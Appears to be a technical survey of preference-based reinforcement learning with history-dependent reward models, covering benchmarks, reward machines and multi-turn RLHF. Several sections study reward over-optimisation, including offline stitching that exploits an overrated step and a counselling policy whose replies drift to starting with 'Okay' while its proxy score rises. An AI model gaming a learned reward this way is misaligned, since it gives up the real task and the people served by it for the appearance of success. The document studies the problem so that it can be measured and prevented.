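w_t = (1/H) Σ_i [exp(q_i · k_t) / Σ_j exp(q_i · k_j)]

If the queries of a three-step segment give the last step shares of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, its weight is 0.8.

The weights always add up to 1, so this network cannot set them all to 1. The closest it can get is a weight of 1/H on every step, which turns the sum into an average. If the segments are of equal length, the network can still predict the same choices as the standard model by making its rewards H times as large.

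The model is fitted with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The researchers made the comparisons themselves, between 100 and 1,000 per task. In two segments they examined from a maze task, the weights spiked when a four-legged robot turned towards the goal or flipped over, while the rewards rose as the robot approached the goal. The model trained better policies than a Markovian reward on most of their benchmarks, but the way they used it introduced two mismatches.

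### Predicting with one sum and training on another

The weighted sum predicts people's choices, but the policy trains on the unweighted step rewards, which can rank behaviours differently. Suppose segment A has step rewards (1, 1, 0), segment B has (0, 0, 1), and the weights in both are (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). The weighted sum is higher for B (0.8 against 0.2), but the unweighted sum is higher for A (2 against 1).

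| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, which predicts the choice | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Unweighted sum, which trains the policy | 2 | 1 |

The model gives a 65% chance that a person prefers B, but a policy that maximises the sum of step rewards will choose A. The error comes from leaving the weights out of the sum, not from the reward model, which is accurate about the person in this example.

Kim and colleagues could not simply multiply each reward by its weight during training, because the weight depends on steps that come after the policy acts. They trained on recorded data, which includes those later steps, but a step in that data belongs to as many as 100 overlapping segments and can have a different weight in each. They leave using the weights to train the policy to future work.

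The comparisons constrain only the weighted total, so the unweighted sum can diverge from it. A trainer can at least measure the effect by ranking held-out pairs by the unweighted sum and counting how often the ranking matches people's choices. If accuracy is much lower than with the weighted total, the policy is training on something other than what the judges preferred.

A better solution may be to drop the weights altogether. A plain sum of history-dependent rewards can already represent any judgment of a whole segment. Let J_t be the judgment a person would give if the segment stopped after step t, with J_0 = 0, and set

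r_t = J_t − J_(t−1)

The intermediate terms cancel, so the rewards add up to the final judgment. For example, the care robot's patients judge by the peak-end rule, so in the episode with discomfort levels of 2, 5, 8 and 1, their judgments after each step are −2, −5, −8 and −4.5. The rewards are therefore −2, −3, −3 and +3.5, which add up to −4.5. Each reward depends only on the past, but their sum gives the ending the influence the rule requires. Weights may still make the model easier to fit from few comparisons, but they do not expand what it can represent.

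The LSTM models that output step rewards already work this way, and Kim and colleagues fitted one of them to comparisons as a baseline. *PrefMMT* (2024), a later transformer model, also puts a plain sum of its history-dependent rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and does any weighting inside the network. During policy training, it takes a sliding window of recent steps as input and uses the reward of the last step.

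The Preference Transformer also uses a sliding window. During policy training it receives only the most recent 100 steps, so it cannot distinguish an agent that picked up a key 101 steps ago from one that never did. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applied the Preference Transformer to a simulated one-legged robot. For the first 600 steps, the transformer's reward varied with a period of 200 steps and responded little to the robot's movements, while a plain Markovian network's reward followed the robot's jumps, landings and falls. The paper attributes this to running the transformer on longer sequences than it was trained on. An LSTM that starts at the beginning of the episode has no fixed cut-off, though its hidden state can also lose old information.

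### A policy that cannot see the past

The second mismatch arises when the reward depends on the past but the policy depends only on the present. For example, suppose a corridor has three cells, with a key on the left and a treasure on the right, and the agent starts in the middle. The agent moves left or right at each of 20 steps and cannot leave the treasure cell once it enters. It earns 1 for every step there if it has the key.

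A policy that sees whether the agent has the key fetches it, walks to the treasure and earns 18. A policy that sees only the agent's position has to treat the middle cell the same way on every visit. It never reaches the treasure if it always goes left, and it arrives without the key if it always goes right. Its best option is to choose at random, going left about 70% of the time, which earns about 9.5 on average. The reward is perfect in all these cases, so a trainer should check that a disappointing policy has the information it needs before blaming a history-dependent reward model.

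Kim and colleagues trained policies that saw only the current state. In an additional test, they added the reward model's output from the previous step to the state, and average scores fell. They suspect the cause was the training algorithm's settings, which its designers had tuned for Markovian problems. The previous reward is also a poor record of the past, because an agent with the key may have received the same reward on the last step as an agent without it. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether a policy with a suitable memory would do better.

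Wang and Li (2025) proved in *Constructing Non-Markovian Decision Process via History Aggregator* that any history-dependent decision problem becomes Markovian if the whole history counts as the state. This is impractical because there are too many histories. An agent with five actions has about 10^70 possible action sequences over 100 steps, so its policy would almost never see the same one twice. The policy instead needs a short summary of the history that keeps the relevant information.

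A summary of the history can come from the reward model, as in Early and colleagues' work, or the policy can learn its own. *MATE* (2026) describes a general scheme in which a memory network condenses the history into a fixed number of values. The policy receives these values along with the current state, and reinforcement learning trains the networks together. The memory network is usually a transformer or a recurrent network. A recurrent network uses the same amount of compute at every step however long the history is, but its training can be unstable.

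Many methods train the memory to predict what the agent will observe next. This can waste effort on details that have no bearing on the reward. Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, train it directly for reward instead. Their agent has a memory with a limited number of possible values. At each step it picks a new value at random, with probabilities that depend on the old value, the last action and the new observation, and then picks an action based on the new value. The algorithm adjusts both choices in the direction

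Σ_t (return from step t onwards) × ∇[log P(memory value at t) + log P(action at t)]

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network weights. A change of memory that tends to come before high returns becomes more likely, just as an action would.

Kar and colleagues tested the method on five simulated problems, including mazes where different places look alike and a machine whose wear the agent cannot see. They took the best policy from each of ten runs, and the method's median score was higher on all five problems than those of two methods that learn to predict observations. However, the learning curves fluctuated because the gradient estimates are noisy.

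The method is guaranteed only to approach a stationary point, where small changes bring no improvement, and that need not be the best policy. In the corridor, training can settle at an average of 9.5 if the memory records nothing about the key and the policy doesn't use the memory, because changing either one alone achieves nothing. The rewards in these experiments were also given in advance. The method has not been tested with a reward model fitted to preferences, which it might exploit more effectively than a policy without memory could.

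Preferences can be circular, with someone preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, but this alone is no reason to give a policy memory. In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) study people who compare single moments, each consisting of a state and an action. Someone who prefers whichever moment is better on at least two of position, speed and stability can have circular preferences, which no reward function can reproduce. The paper proves that some policy based only on the current state does at least as well on average as any other policy, including those that use the full history. This policy may have to choose its actions at random. The proof assumes that the environment eventually settles into a single recurring set of states under any fixed policy. There is reason to give a policy memory when people's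 judgment of a moment depends on what came before it.

### Rewards that depend on what happens next

People who watch a finished clip know how each action turned out, and may judge the action by its outcome. In *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024) let the reward for a step depend on the next k steps of the segment, or on as many as remain. Their example has a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with a 10% chance of a good outcome and a 90% chance of a bad one. Four comparisons include five segments with a gamble, and the gamble succeeds in three of the five. A Markovian reward model fitted to these comparisons may assign a high reward to gambling.

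Their method has three stages:

1. A network called a variational autoencoder learns from a large set of unlabelled recordings to compress the next k steps into a short code. It also learns which codes are likely to follow a given state and action.
2. A reward model learns from the comparisons. It takes the state, the action and the code for what actually happened next, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses the plain sum of its outputs.
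3. To produce rewards for policy training, the method draws many likely codes for each state and action and averages the reward over them.

Suppose the model gives the gamble a reward of 1 when it succeeds and −1 when it fails. The average reward would be 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 with the proportions in the comparisons, which is better than the safe action, but it is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 with the proportions in the unlabelled recordings. This method takes the value of each outcome from the comparisons and its probability from the recordings.

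Both models predicted every comparison correctly, but over 500 runs the Markovian model gave the gamble a higher reward than the safe action almost half the time, while the hindsight model consistently ranked the two correctly. As in the example of the robot and the cup, moving reward from one step to another can leave every total, and so the best policy, unchanged. The reward in some of the runs that favoured the gamble may therefore have been unhelpfully shaped rather than wrong, and the researchers acknowledge that policy training could still have found the safe action.

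After the averaging, the reward depends only on the current state and action, so a policy without memory can pursue it fully. This avoids the second mismatch, but the method cannot solve the key task, because no reward that depends only on the current state and action makes the right plan the best one there. The averages also reflect the behaviour in the recordings. If the recorded agents seldom used an opportunity, the method will undervalue creating one, even for a policy that would use it well. Increasing k generally improved the results up to a point, after which they fluctuated or declined, probably because long futures are hard to compress accurately.

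### Choosing a model

If the trainer knows which fact is missing from the state, the best solution is to add it, as with the "has key" flag, and use the standard reward model. This needs the fewest labels, and anyone who inspects the reward can see what it depends on.

When the task has a known order of stages, the trainer can write that order as a reward machine. This is a small automaton with a node for each stage, rules for moving between nodes, and rewards that depend on the current node. The key task needs two nodes, "no key" and "has key". Entering the key zone moves the agent from "no key" to "has key", and a step in the treasure zone gives a reward of 1 only at "has key". The policy receives the current node as part of the state.

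Larger machines are harder to write by hand, and researchers have developed ways to learn them. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) presents REMAP, an algorithm in which a teacher compares sequences of events and checks proposed machines. Someone must first decide which events count, such as entering the key zone, and checking a whole machine is much harder than choosing between two clips. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) needs neither named events nor observed rewards, but it assumes access to a policy that is already optimal for the task. Several machines can lead to the same policy, so behaviour alone cannot show which one the person had in mind, and the paper defines the one with the fewest nodes as minimal.

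A learned hidden state suits cases where judgments depend on history but nobody can specify what in the history matters. Early and colleagues give the example of a gymnastics display, which judges can score even though it is hard to define where each manoeuvre begins and ends. An LSTM with a plain sum of step rewards is a sensible first choice, because the policy trains on the same quantity that predicted the judgments and can use the hidden state as its memory. It is hard to say how many labels are enough, because Early and colleagues had thousands of exact totals per task, and a comparison contains much less information than a total.

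The trainer should fit a Markovian model to the same labels and compare it with the recurrent model on held-out judgments, including pairs that differ only in the order of events. If the recurrent model predicts no better, the Markovian model is preferable, because a reward that can depend on any pattern in the past can be wrong in more ways.

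## Testing whether history-aware models give better policies

Researchers have compared history-aware and Markovian rewards mainly by training simulated robots on them. In the original tests, policies trained on the Preference Transformer's rewards did much better than those trained on Markovian rewards. When other teams later repeated some of the tasks with better-tuned Markovian models, most of that lead disappeared.

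### The original comparison

Kim and colleagues fitted three reward models to the same human comparisons: a Markovian network, an LSTM whose step rewards simply add up, and their transformer. They used each model to assign a reward to every step in a large set of recordings. They then trained a policy on each model's rewards with an offline reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns only from recorded behaviour.

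The tests used twelve sets of recordings, four for each of three kinds of task. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze. In the locomotion tasks, a one-legged robot (Hopper) or a two-legged one (Walker) has to move forward without wasting energy. In the manipulation tasks, a robot arm has to lift a cube or put a can in a bin. Scores for AntMaze and locomotion run from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an expert, and the score for manipulation is the success rate.

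| Average score | Markovian | LSTM | Transformer | Benchmark's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Locomotion | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Manipulation | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The transformer came first in all three averages and nearly matched the benchmark's own reward on locomotion. But about 18 points of its 21-point locomotion lead over the Markovian model came from one set of recordings, taken from a partly trained Hopper policy. On that set, the transformer averaged 84.5 and the Markovian model 11.6. The Markovian model's standard deviation over eight runs was 30.3, so the training was very unstable.

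History dependence alone did not guarantee a gain. The LSTM can also use earlier events, but it scored below the Markovian model on six of the twelve sets of recordings.

Kim and colleagues also watched the AntMaze policies and judged them without knowing which reward had trained each one. They preferred the policies trained with the transformer's reward to those trained with either of the other two. They had also given the original comparisons, so the result shows that the policies suited their own taste but is only weak evidence about what other people would prefer.

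### A better-tuned Markovian reward

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, used the same human comparisons for locomotion and manipulation. They tuned the Markovian model carefully and augmented the data by training on random shorter pieces of each clip as well as on whole clips. A Markovian model can score a piece without knowing what came before it. This augmentation does not suit a history-dependent model, because cutting off the start of a clip may remove the event that explains the judgment.

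The tuned Markovian model averaged 83.7 over the eight sets of recordings. On the same eight, the published scores average 79.2 for the transformer, 67.6 for the original Markovian model and 81.5 for the benchmark's own reward. Tuning and augmentation therefore gained 16 points, more than the transformer's original 12-point lead. Hejna and Sadigh's own method, which has no memory of earlier steps, also averaged 79.2. It fits the comparisons through the policy's value estimates, without a separate reward network.

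This comparison was not well controlled. Hejna and Sadigh copied the transformer's scores from the original paper and did not run it again, so the two models differ in code and in the number of runs (five against eight), and only the Markovian model received the new tuning. Almost all of the difference in averages also comes from one set of Hopper recordings, half of them from an expert, where the tuned Markovian model scored 103.0 and the transformer scored 69.0 with a standard deviation of 33.9. Without that set, the averages are 81.0 and 80.7, so the sensible reading is that the two models performed about equally well.

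Gao and colleagues, who developed the hindsight method described earlier, ran both models using the same code. The table lists their locomotion scores alongside the others.

| Recordings | Markovian, original | Markovian, 2023 re-test | Markovian, 2024 re-test | Transformer, original | Transformer, 2024 re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, partly trained | 11.6 | 70.2 | 64.3 | 84.5 | 77.4 |
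| Hopper, half expert | 57.8 | 103.0 | 86.3 | 69.0 | 78.7 |
| Walker, partly trained | 72.1 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 71.3 | 64.0 |
| Walker, half expert | 108.3 | 109.1 | 90.8 | 110.1 | 102.2 |
| Average | 62.4 | 87.8 | 77.7 | 83.7 | 80.6 |

In the 2024 re-test, the transformer led by 3 points on average, with each model ahead on two sets of recordings. Standard deviations reached 28 points, so this lead means little. The choice of implementation mattered more than the choice of model. On the first row, the same kind of Markovian model, fitted to the same human comparisons, scored from 11.6 to 70.2 depending on the implementation. Gao and colleagues report that details such as reward rescaling can have a significant effect.

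A recent robot-navigation experiment shows the same sensitivity within a single kind of model. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, fitted a Markovian reward to 350 human comparisons and combined it with a hand-written task reward. They then refitted the learned reward with penalties on large rewards and on abrupt changes from one step to the next. When the learned reward had the higher of two weights, the penalties raised the share of runs that reached the goal safely from 65.0% to 81.7%. A team that made this kind of improvement only to its new model could easily mistake the resulting gain for an advantage of the model itself.

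Neither re-test included AntMaze, where the transformer had its largest lead, 29 points. Kim and colleagues think it did best there because the robot's direction of travel and the goal's location matter so much. Until somebody tunes a Markovian model equally well on AntMaze, this lead remains the best benchmark evidence for history-aware rewards, though it comes from one team.

### Episodes longer than the training clips

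*In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* also re-tested the transformer, using crowdworkers' comparisons of 200-step clips. On recordings of partly trained agents, policies trained on the transformer's rewards scored lower than those trained on a simple network's rewards, and their scores fluctuated more during training. The paper's own method therefore uses the simple network.

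The cause was probably episode length. A transformer receives a code for each step's position in the sequence, and if it was trained only on positions 1 to 200, it has not learned what the code for position 201 means. Robot episodes in these benchmarks can last 1,000 steps. One workaround is to cut an episode into five pieces of 200 steps and score each separately, but the model then starts each piece with no memory of the previous one. The rewards therefore repeat every 200 steps, as in the Hopper episode described earlier, and a policy trained on them responds partly to the arbitrary points where the episode was cut.

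Kim and colleagues avoided these cuts by sliding a window along the episode and using only the reward for its last step. The failure therefore comes from one way of applying the model and does not show that people ignore history when they judge behaviour. A trainer can detect it by plotting the rewards for a few full-length episodes and checking whether they change with the behaviour or with the time elapsed. Another useful test is to score the same stretch of behaviour near the start and near the end of an episode, keeping the relevant earlier events the same.

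### Easier learning or a better description

Even if the transformer's lead on AntMaze is real, it could come from better reward shaping rather than a better description of what people want. One way to check is to use judges who are certain to ignore history.

Kim and colleagues also ran this test. A program compared the clips by adding up the benchmark's own reward, which depends only on the current state and action. A Markovian model can represent such judgments perfectly, so a history-aware model has no advantage in specification. The table shows the transformer's lead over the Markovian model, in points, with each kind of judge.

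| Transformer's lead | Human judges | Program as judge |
|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 29.2 | 23.7 |
| Locomotion | 21.3 | 0.5 |
| Manipulation | 1.9 | 0.3 |

On AntMaze, about four-fifths of the lead remained when history could not have affected the judgments. Kim and colleagues suggest that the transformer used the past to produce a "better-shaped reward". Early and colleagues suggest the same explanation for two tasks on which their learned rewards produced better policies than the true reward did. Neither team tested shaping separately from other possible causes, such as smoother training.

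On locomotion, the transformer's lead almost disappeared when the program judged the comparisons instead of people. Although this would be expected if people's judgements depended on history and the program's did not, the original Markovian model had probably just failed to learn from the human comparisons, since the tuned Markovian model matched the transformer on them.

People and the program often disagreed about which clip was better, and Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the program misses the context of the behaviour. The disagreement is weaker evidence for history dependence than it seems, because the missing context can be part of the current state. In one example, the program chose an ant robot that was nearer the goal, while the person chose the other because the nearer one had flipped onto its back, which is visible in a single frame. The judges were also instructed to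 mark down robots that were falling or heading away from the goal, and simulators of this kind normally record a robot's pose and velocity in the current state. A Markovian reward can use that information, but the benchmark's reward did not account for the robot being upside down.

The hindsight method gives another reason to doubt that memory explains the gains. In Gao and colleagues' tests, it averaged 90.0 on locomotion, against 80.6 for the transformer and 77.7 for the Markovian model. On two sets of recordings of a robot hand turning a pen, it scored 70.9 and 33.1, while the other two scored between 11 and 15. Yet its final reward for the policy depends only on the current state and action, so these gains did not require a reward that depends on history. The method may have learned a better specification, since it corrects for lucky outcomes in the comparisons, or it may have divided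 the credit between steps more helpfully.

In the main benchmark tests, the policies saw only the current state, even when the reward depended on history. Hejna and Sadigh call this theoretically inconsistent, because the training algorithm assumes that the reward depends only on the current state. When Kim and colleagues added the previous reward as an extra input, the transformer's average score fell from 49.4 to 37.8 on AntMaze and from 83.7 to 76.9 on locomotion. The benchmarks may therefore understate what a history-aware reward could achieve with a suitable policy. The observed gains are also unlikely to have come from policies remembering and acting on earlier events.

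#### Two backflips

The best sign that history-aware models specify tasks better comes from a demonstration outside the benchmarks. Kim and colleagues used 300 human comparisons to teach the Hopper robot to perform two backflips in each jump. This time the policy acted in the simulator as it learned. After every 10,000 steps, the team gave 100 new comparisons and refitted the reward model, for three rounds in total. A policy trained with a Markovian reward failed to learn the double flip.

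History matters in this task because a robot that lands after one flip can have the same pose and speed as a robot that lands after two. Unless the state records the number of flips, a Markovian reward has to give both landings the same score. A history-aware model can tell them apart by counting the flips.

The demonstration is still weak evidence. Kim and colleagues do not report how many attempts succeeded with either model, and no other team has repeated it. A Markovian reward for spinning fast while high off the ground might also have produced extra flips, so the failure could have come from training. A useful follow-up would set exactly two flips as the goal and count how often each policy performed one, two or three.

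#### Preferences from an automaton

Tasks with a known order of stages allow a cleaner test, because a program can then give history-dependent judgments. Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *RLAF*, used an automaton like the one in a reward machine to compare trajectories. In one of their six simulated tasks, the agent has to find a key, open a chest to get a sword, pick up a shield and only then fight a dragon. The automaton's main scoring rule is

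score = w_s × (subgoals completed in the right order) − w_d × (distance to the next subgoal)

where w_s is much larger than w_d. The trajectory with the higher score wins the comparison, and a reward model learns from the results. It receives the automaton's current stage as an input, in the same way as a reward model with a "has key" flag.

Policies trained on these learned rewards generally learned more efficiently than policies trained on several kinds of hand-written reward. Alinejad and colleagues did not test a learned reward without the stage information, so this result does not show what history contributes. The experiment also favours the learned reward for a reason unrelated to specification. The automaton's distance term ranks an agent two steps from the chest above one six steps away, so the reward model can learn to reward progress. Two of the hand-written rewards gave 1 for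 completing a stage and subtracted 0.1 for other steps, which provided no such guidance between stages. Alinejad and colleagues stress that they never add the score to the policy's reward, but the distance information still reaches the policy through the preference comparisons.

### Why the benchmarks do not measure over-optimisation

The benchmark results include task scores, usually from the end of training, but not the proxy scores needed to detect over-optimisation. Hejna and Sadigh mention that their method often did best before the end of training, and that stopping early would have put it ahead of the transformer on one set of Hopper recordings. They think this happened because both the policy and the implied reward keep changing during training. Over-optimisation would produce a similar decline, and we can't tell the two causes apart without the proxy scores.

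Offline training also optimises the reward only weakly. Its algorithms discourage actions that are rare in the recordings, because nobody can check what those actions would have led to. The policy therefore stays close to behaviour that resembles the reward model's training data, where the model is most reliable. A reward model with serious errors elsewhere may do well in such a test but fail when a policy is free to explore.

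Some exploitation is still possible, as a small example in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization* shows. The recordings contain a good route from the start through A to the goal, a bad route from the start through B to somewhere else, and a route from a different starting place through B to the goal. The reward model gives the step from B to the goal 3 points when it deserves 2. An offline algorithm can then join parts of the last two recordings and send the agent from the start through B to the goal, a route that no recording contains. This route is worse than the one through A, but the error makes it look better.

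The task scores are also an imperfect gold standard for human preferences. The same paper notes that the benchmark for HalfCheetah, a running robot, may reward movement on two legs that people do not want, so a policy that people prefer can score lower. Kim and colleagues' test with the program as judge avoids this problem because the same reward supplied the comparisons and graded the policies. It is therefore the closest of these tests to the gold-reward method, but its gold reward was Markovian and the test did not vary the strength of optimisation.

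Alinejad and colleagues let their policies act in the environment, and they prove that the resulting policy is close to the best one if the learned return is close to the true return on the trajectories that policy visits. In over-optimisation, the policy leaves the region where this condition holds. Their theorem explains why an accurate reward is enough, but it gives no guarantee for a reward that is accurate only on the data used to fit it.

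No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have plotted proxy and gold scores for Markovian and history-aware models as optimisation increases. *PrefMoE* (2026) describes a general move towards transformers and other sequence models, on the grounds that human preferences are often non-Markovian, but it addresses the problem of comparisons from judges who disagree with each other.

### The missing experiment

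The key task illustrates what such an experiment could find. The best Markovian fit to this task assigned a reward of 3.33 per step in the key zone and 0.33 in the treasure zone, although treasure counts only after a visit to the key zone. Suppose a starting policy produces the following behaviour.

| Behaviour | Probability | Gold score | Markovian proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step in the key zone, then 10 in the treasure zone | 5% | 10 | 6.67 |
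| 10 steps in the treasure zone without the key | 20% | 0 | 3.33 |
| Neither zone | 74.9% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 steps in the key zone, no treasure | 0.1% | 0 | 16.67 |

On pairs with one success and one failure, the Markovian reward ranks the success higher 99.9% of the time. It is wrong only when the failure is the rare trajectory that lingers in the key zone. A history-aware model that has learned the rule exactly would rank every pair correctly, but no ordinary test set would reveal this difference.

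Best-of-n selection quickly reveals the difference between the two proxies. With n draws, the Markovian proxy picks a success if at least one draw is a success and none is the rare failure. The probability of this is 0.999^n − 0.949^n. The perfect history-aware proxy needs only one success, so its probability of picking one is 1 − 0.95^n. Multiplying each probability by 10 gives the corresponding average gold score.

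| n | Gold score, Markovian proxy | Gold score, perfect history-aware proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 10.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

A benchmark that stopped at n = 10 would show a tie between the two models. The large difference at higher n assumes a perfect history-aware model, and a real one would make errors. An LSTM, for instance, might learn to treat any long detour as a sign that the agent has the key. Its errors could be rare but just as easy to exploit as the Markovian model's. An experiment is needed to determine which errors optimisation finds first.

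A suitable experiment would have these parts:

1. Choose two gold rewards for the same environment, one that depends on history and one that does not. A program or an automaton can supply both, as long as the history-dependent one omits any bonus for distance.
2. Fit Markovian and history-aware reward models to each gold reward's comparisons. The clips must be long enough to contain both the event that matters and its consequence.
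3. Pair up models of the two types that are equally accurate on held-out comparisons, by varying how many comparisons each one receives. Report a second set of results with equal numbers of comparisons, since that is the choice a trainer actually faces.
4. Give every policy the same information about the past, such as the true "has key" flag.
5. Optimise with best-of-n and with reinforcement learning, well beyond the point where the gold score peaks.
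6. Record the proxy score, the gold score and the KL divergence from the starting policy throughout.

The test needs both history-dependent and Markovian gold rewards because a history-aware model might resist exploitation for reasons unrelated to history. If it resists exploitation better only when the gold reward depends on history, the likely reason is that it is better specified. If it has the same advantage with a Markovian gold reward, the cause is something else, perhaps a smoother reward or a network that is easier to fit.

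With multi-step trajectories, unlike single chatbot responses, best-of-n can help distinguish a reward that ranks behaviour better from one that is only easier to learn from. It ranks finished trajectories by their total reward, and undiscounted potential-based shaping doesn't change that ranking if all trajectories begin in the same state and the potential is zero once an episode ends. A history-aware reward that helps only in reinforcement learning is therefore probably just easier to learn from, while one that also delays the peak under best-of-n ranks behaviour better. The environment should be deterministic, because otherwise best-of-n will also select trajectories in which the agent was lucky.

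For reinforcement learning, the horizontal axis needs a divergence for whole trajectories. The environment's own probabilities are the same for both policies and cancel, which leaves

KL = average over the trained policy's trajectories of Σ_t KL(trained policy at step t, starting policy at step t)

where each term compares the two policies' action probabilities in the situation the agent has reached. Plotting against this distance, and not against training steps, keeps a fast learner from looking like a badly over-optimised one merely because it has moved further.

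Two reward models can be equally accurate but make different errors, so the experiment needs several models of each type. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates this with two proxies for a choice among five outputs. The largest error is 0.9 in both. One proxy overrates two rare, bad outputs, and as optimisation increases, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 before falling to 0.40. The other overrates the most common output, and the true reward falls from the start. With only one reward model of each type, chance differences of this kind could determine which type appears to give better policies.

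The experiment should also vary the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues point out that earlier studies of over-optimisation often took the proxy as given, without examining how much optimisation its training data could support. A history-aware model has more to learn from each comparison, so it might over-optimise sooner than a Markovian one with a few hundred comparisons and later with many thousands. A trainer would want to know the number of comparisons at which this order reverses.

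Average scores can hide how the proxy and gold rewards differ on the behaviour that the proxy rates highest, which influences training most. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) therefore compares the whole distributions of proxy and gold scores, after rescaling them so that rewards that rank policies identically count as equal. Shang and colleagues mention other measures that also ignore changes to a reward if the ranking of policies stays the same. In a small environment with a known gold reward, such a measure could show whether a history-aware model is closer to that reward before anyone trains a policy on it.

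If the history-aware models held up better, the next step would be to replace the program with human judges. The models might also learn these judges' mistakes, so people with more time would grade the final policies.

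## Judging whole conversations and long tasks

A language reward model reads the prompt and the full response, so it can take account of previous turns and earlier parts of the response. But it scores the response before anyone knows how the user will reply, whether the advice will work, or whether the conversation will change what the user wants.

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) argue that raters need to see how a conversation unfolds. Their example is a user who asks something that a chatbot cannot answer well without more information. A direct answer looks more helpful than a clarifying question, but the question may lead to a much better answer two turns later.

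### Comparing whole conversations

In their method, a judge compares two finished conversations that began in the same way. The aim is a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy, and this does not require a reward function. To improve single replies from a verdict on the whole conversation, the algorithm, called MTPO, estimates Q(x, y). Leaving aside a KL penalty, this is the probability that a conversation which continues from situation x with reply y will beat a fresh conversation by the current policy. The update is

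new probability of y ∝ (starting policy's probability)^(αη) × (current probability)^(1−αη) × exp(η Q(x, y))

where η is the step size and α sets the pull towards the starting policy. A reply becomes more likely if the conversations that contain it tend to win, even if it looks poor on its own.

Shani and colleagues tested this on a language model that plays a teacher. Its simulated student has a preferred way of learning, which the teacher isn't told. Google's Gemini Ultra model supplied the preferences. In the single-turn baseline, it compared two replies at one point in a lesson and chose the one with the better effect on the whole conversation. The table shows how often Gemini Ultra preferred the first policy's conversations.

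| Comparison | 770-million-parameter teacher | 3-billion-parameter teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF against single-turn RLHF | 55% | 82% |
| MTPO variant against single-turn RLHF | 72% | about 94% |
| MTPO variant against multi-turn RLHF | 71% | 86% |

The top row is the fairest test of conversation-level feedback because both policies trained on a Bradley-Terry reward model, whereas MTPO also changes the training algorithm. The benefit in that row is slight for the smaller teacher and large for the bigger one, but two sizes are too few to explain the difference.

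Another baseline played both alternative replies out to the end of the lesson before the judge compared them, but still trained each turn separately. Although its labels therefore reflected how lessons ended, a smaller judge preferred its lessons to the simple baseline's only 48.5% of the time. The researchers suspect that the labels went out of date because they were based on how the old policy continued after each reply. Learned advantages also go out of date when the environment changes.

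These experiments did not measure over-optimisation. They compared only finished policies, and the model that judged them had also supplied the training preferences. A second task, in which a car dealer haggles with a customer, has an independent score, the sale price. The price averaged 58.6 for MTPO trained on a learned preference model, 58.4 for reinforcement learning on the price itself, and 53.2 for multi-turn RLHF. Training on learned preferences therefore did not lower the price compared with training on the price directly, but a measurement at one point in training does not show whether the price would have fallen later.

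#### Teaching a reward model about several turns

*InterMT* (2025) distinguishes "prefix" preferences, which compare the next reply after a shared history, from "chain" preferences, which compare complete conversations that start from the same question. Most public datasets contain the prefix kind. In *MUSIC*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated the chain kind automatically. Gemini 1.5 Pro continued part of a real conversation twice, playing both user and assistant for up to five more turns each time. In one version, the software altered each user message before the assistant saw it, then stored the assistant's answer beside the original message, so the conversation goes slightly wrong at every turn.

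They added 31,000 such pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones and trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model. To test it, they had an assistant generate up to eight candidate replies at each of three turns and keep the one the reward model scored highest. Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the resulting conversations to those selected by a reward model trained on the ordinary pairs alone, and the gap generally widened with more candidates.

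This is encouraging, but the optimisation was weak. Picking the best of eight replies gives a KL divergence of at most 1.2 nats per turn, or 3.6 over three turns, whereas the 2022 over-optimisation experiments went to 10. The test did not track how proxy and gold scores changed as optimisation increased, and the judge was the same model that had written the flawed conversations. The reward model was trained on whole conversations, but in the test it selected each reply without access to the turns that followed.

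This work rarely uses people as judges. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) calls it "often impractical" to collect comparisons of long conversations. Reading two conversations takes far longer than reading two replies, and the judge's single choice has to guide the training of perhaps a dozen replies. In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues prove guarantees for finding the best policy from noisy comparisons of this kind. They cite multi-turn conversation as a motivation, but their experiments use simulations and image generation.

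### Longer conversations with the same reward model

A less demanding option is to keep a reward model that scores single replies and train the policy on longer conversations. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* and did measure over-optimisation. Their policy acts as a clinical counsellor, and they trained their reward model on the preferences of clinical psychologists. Their stand-in for the gold reward was MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health support conversations graded by a language model.

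When the policy trained on one reply at a time, its MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and averaged 3.39 over the last quarter of training, while the reward model's score kept rising. The score for natural, unrepetitive communication fell most, from 3.29 to 2.52. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. Starting a single reply this way is not a fault, so a judge who sees replies separately has no reason to mark it down.

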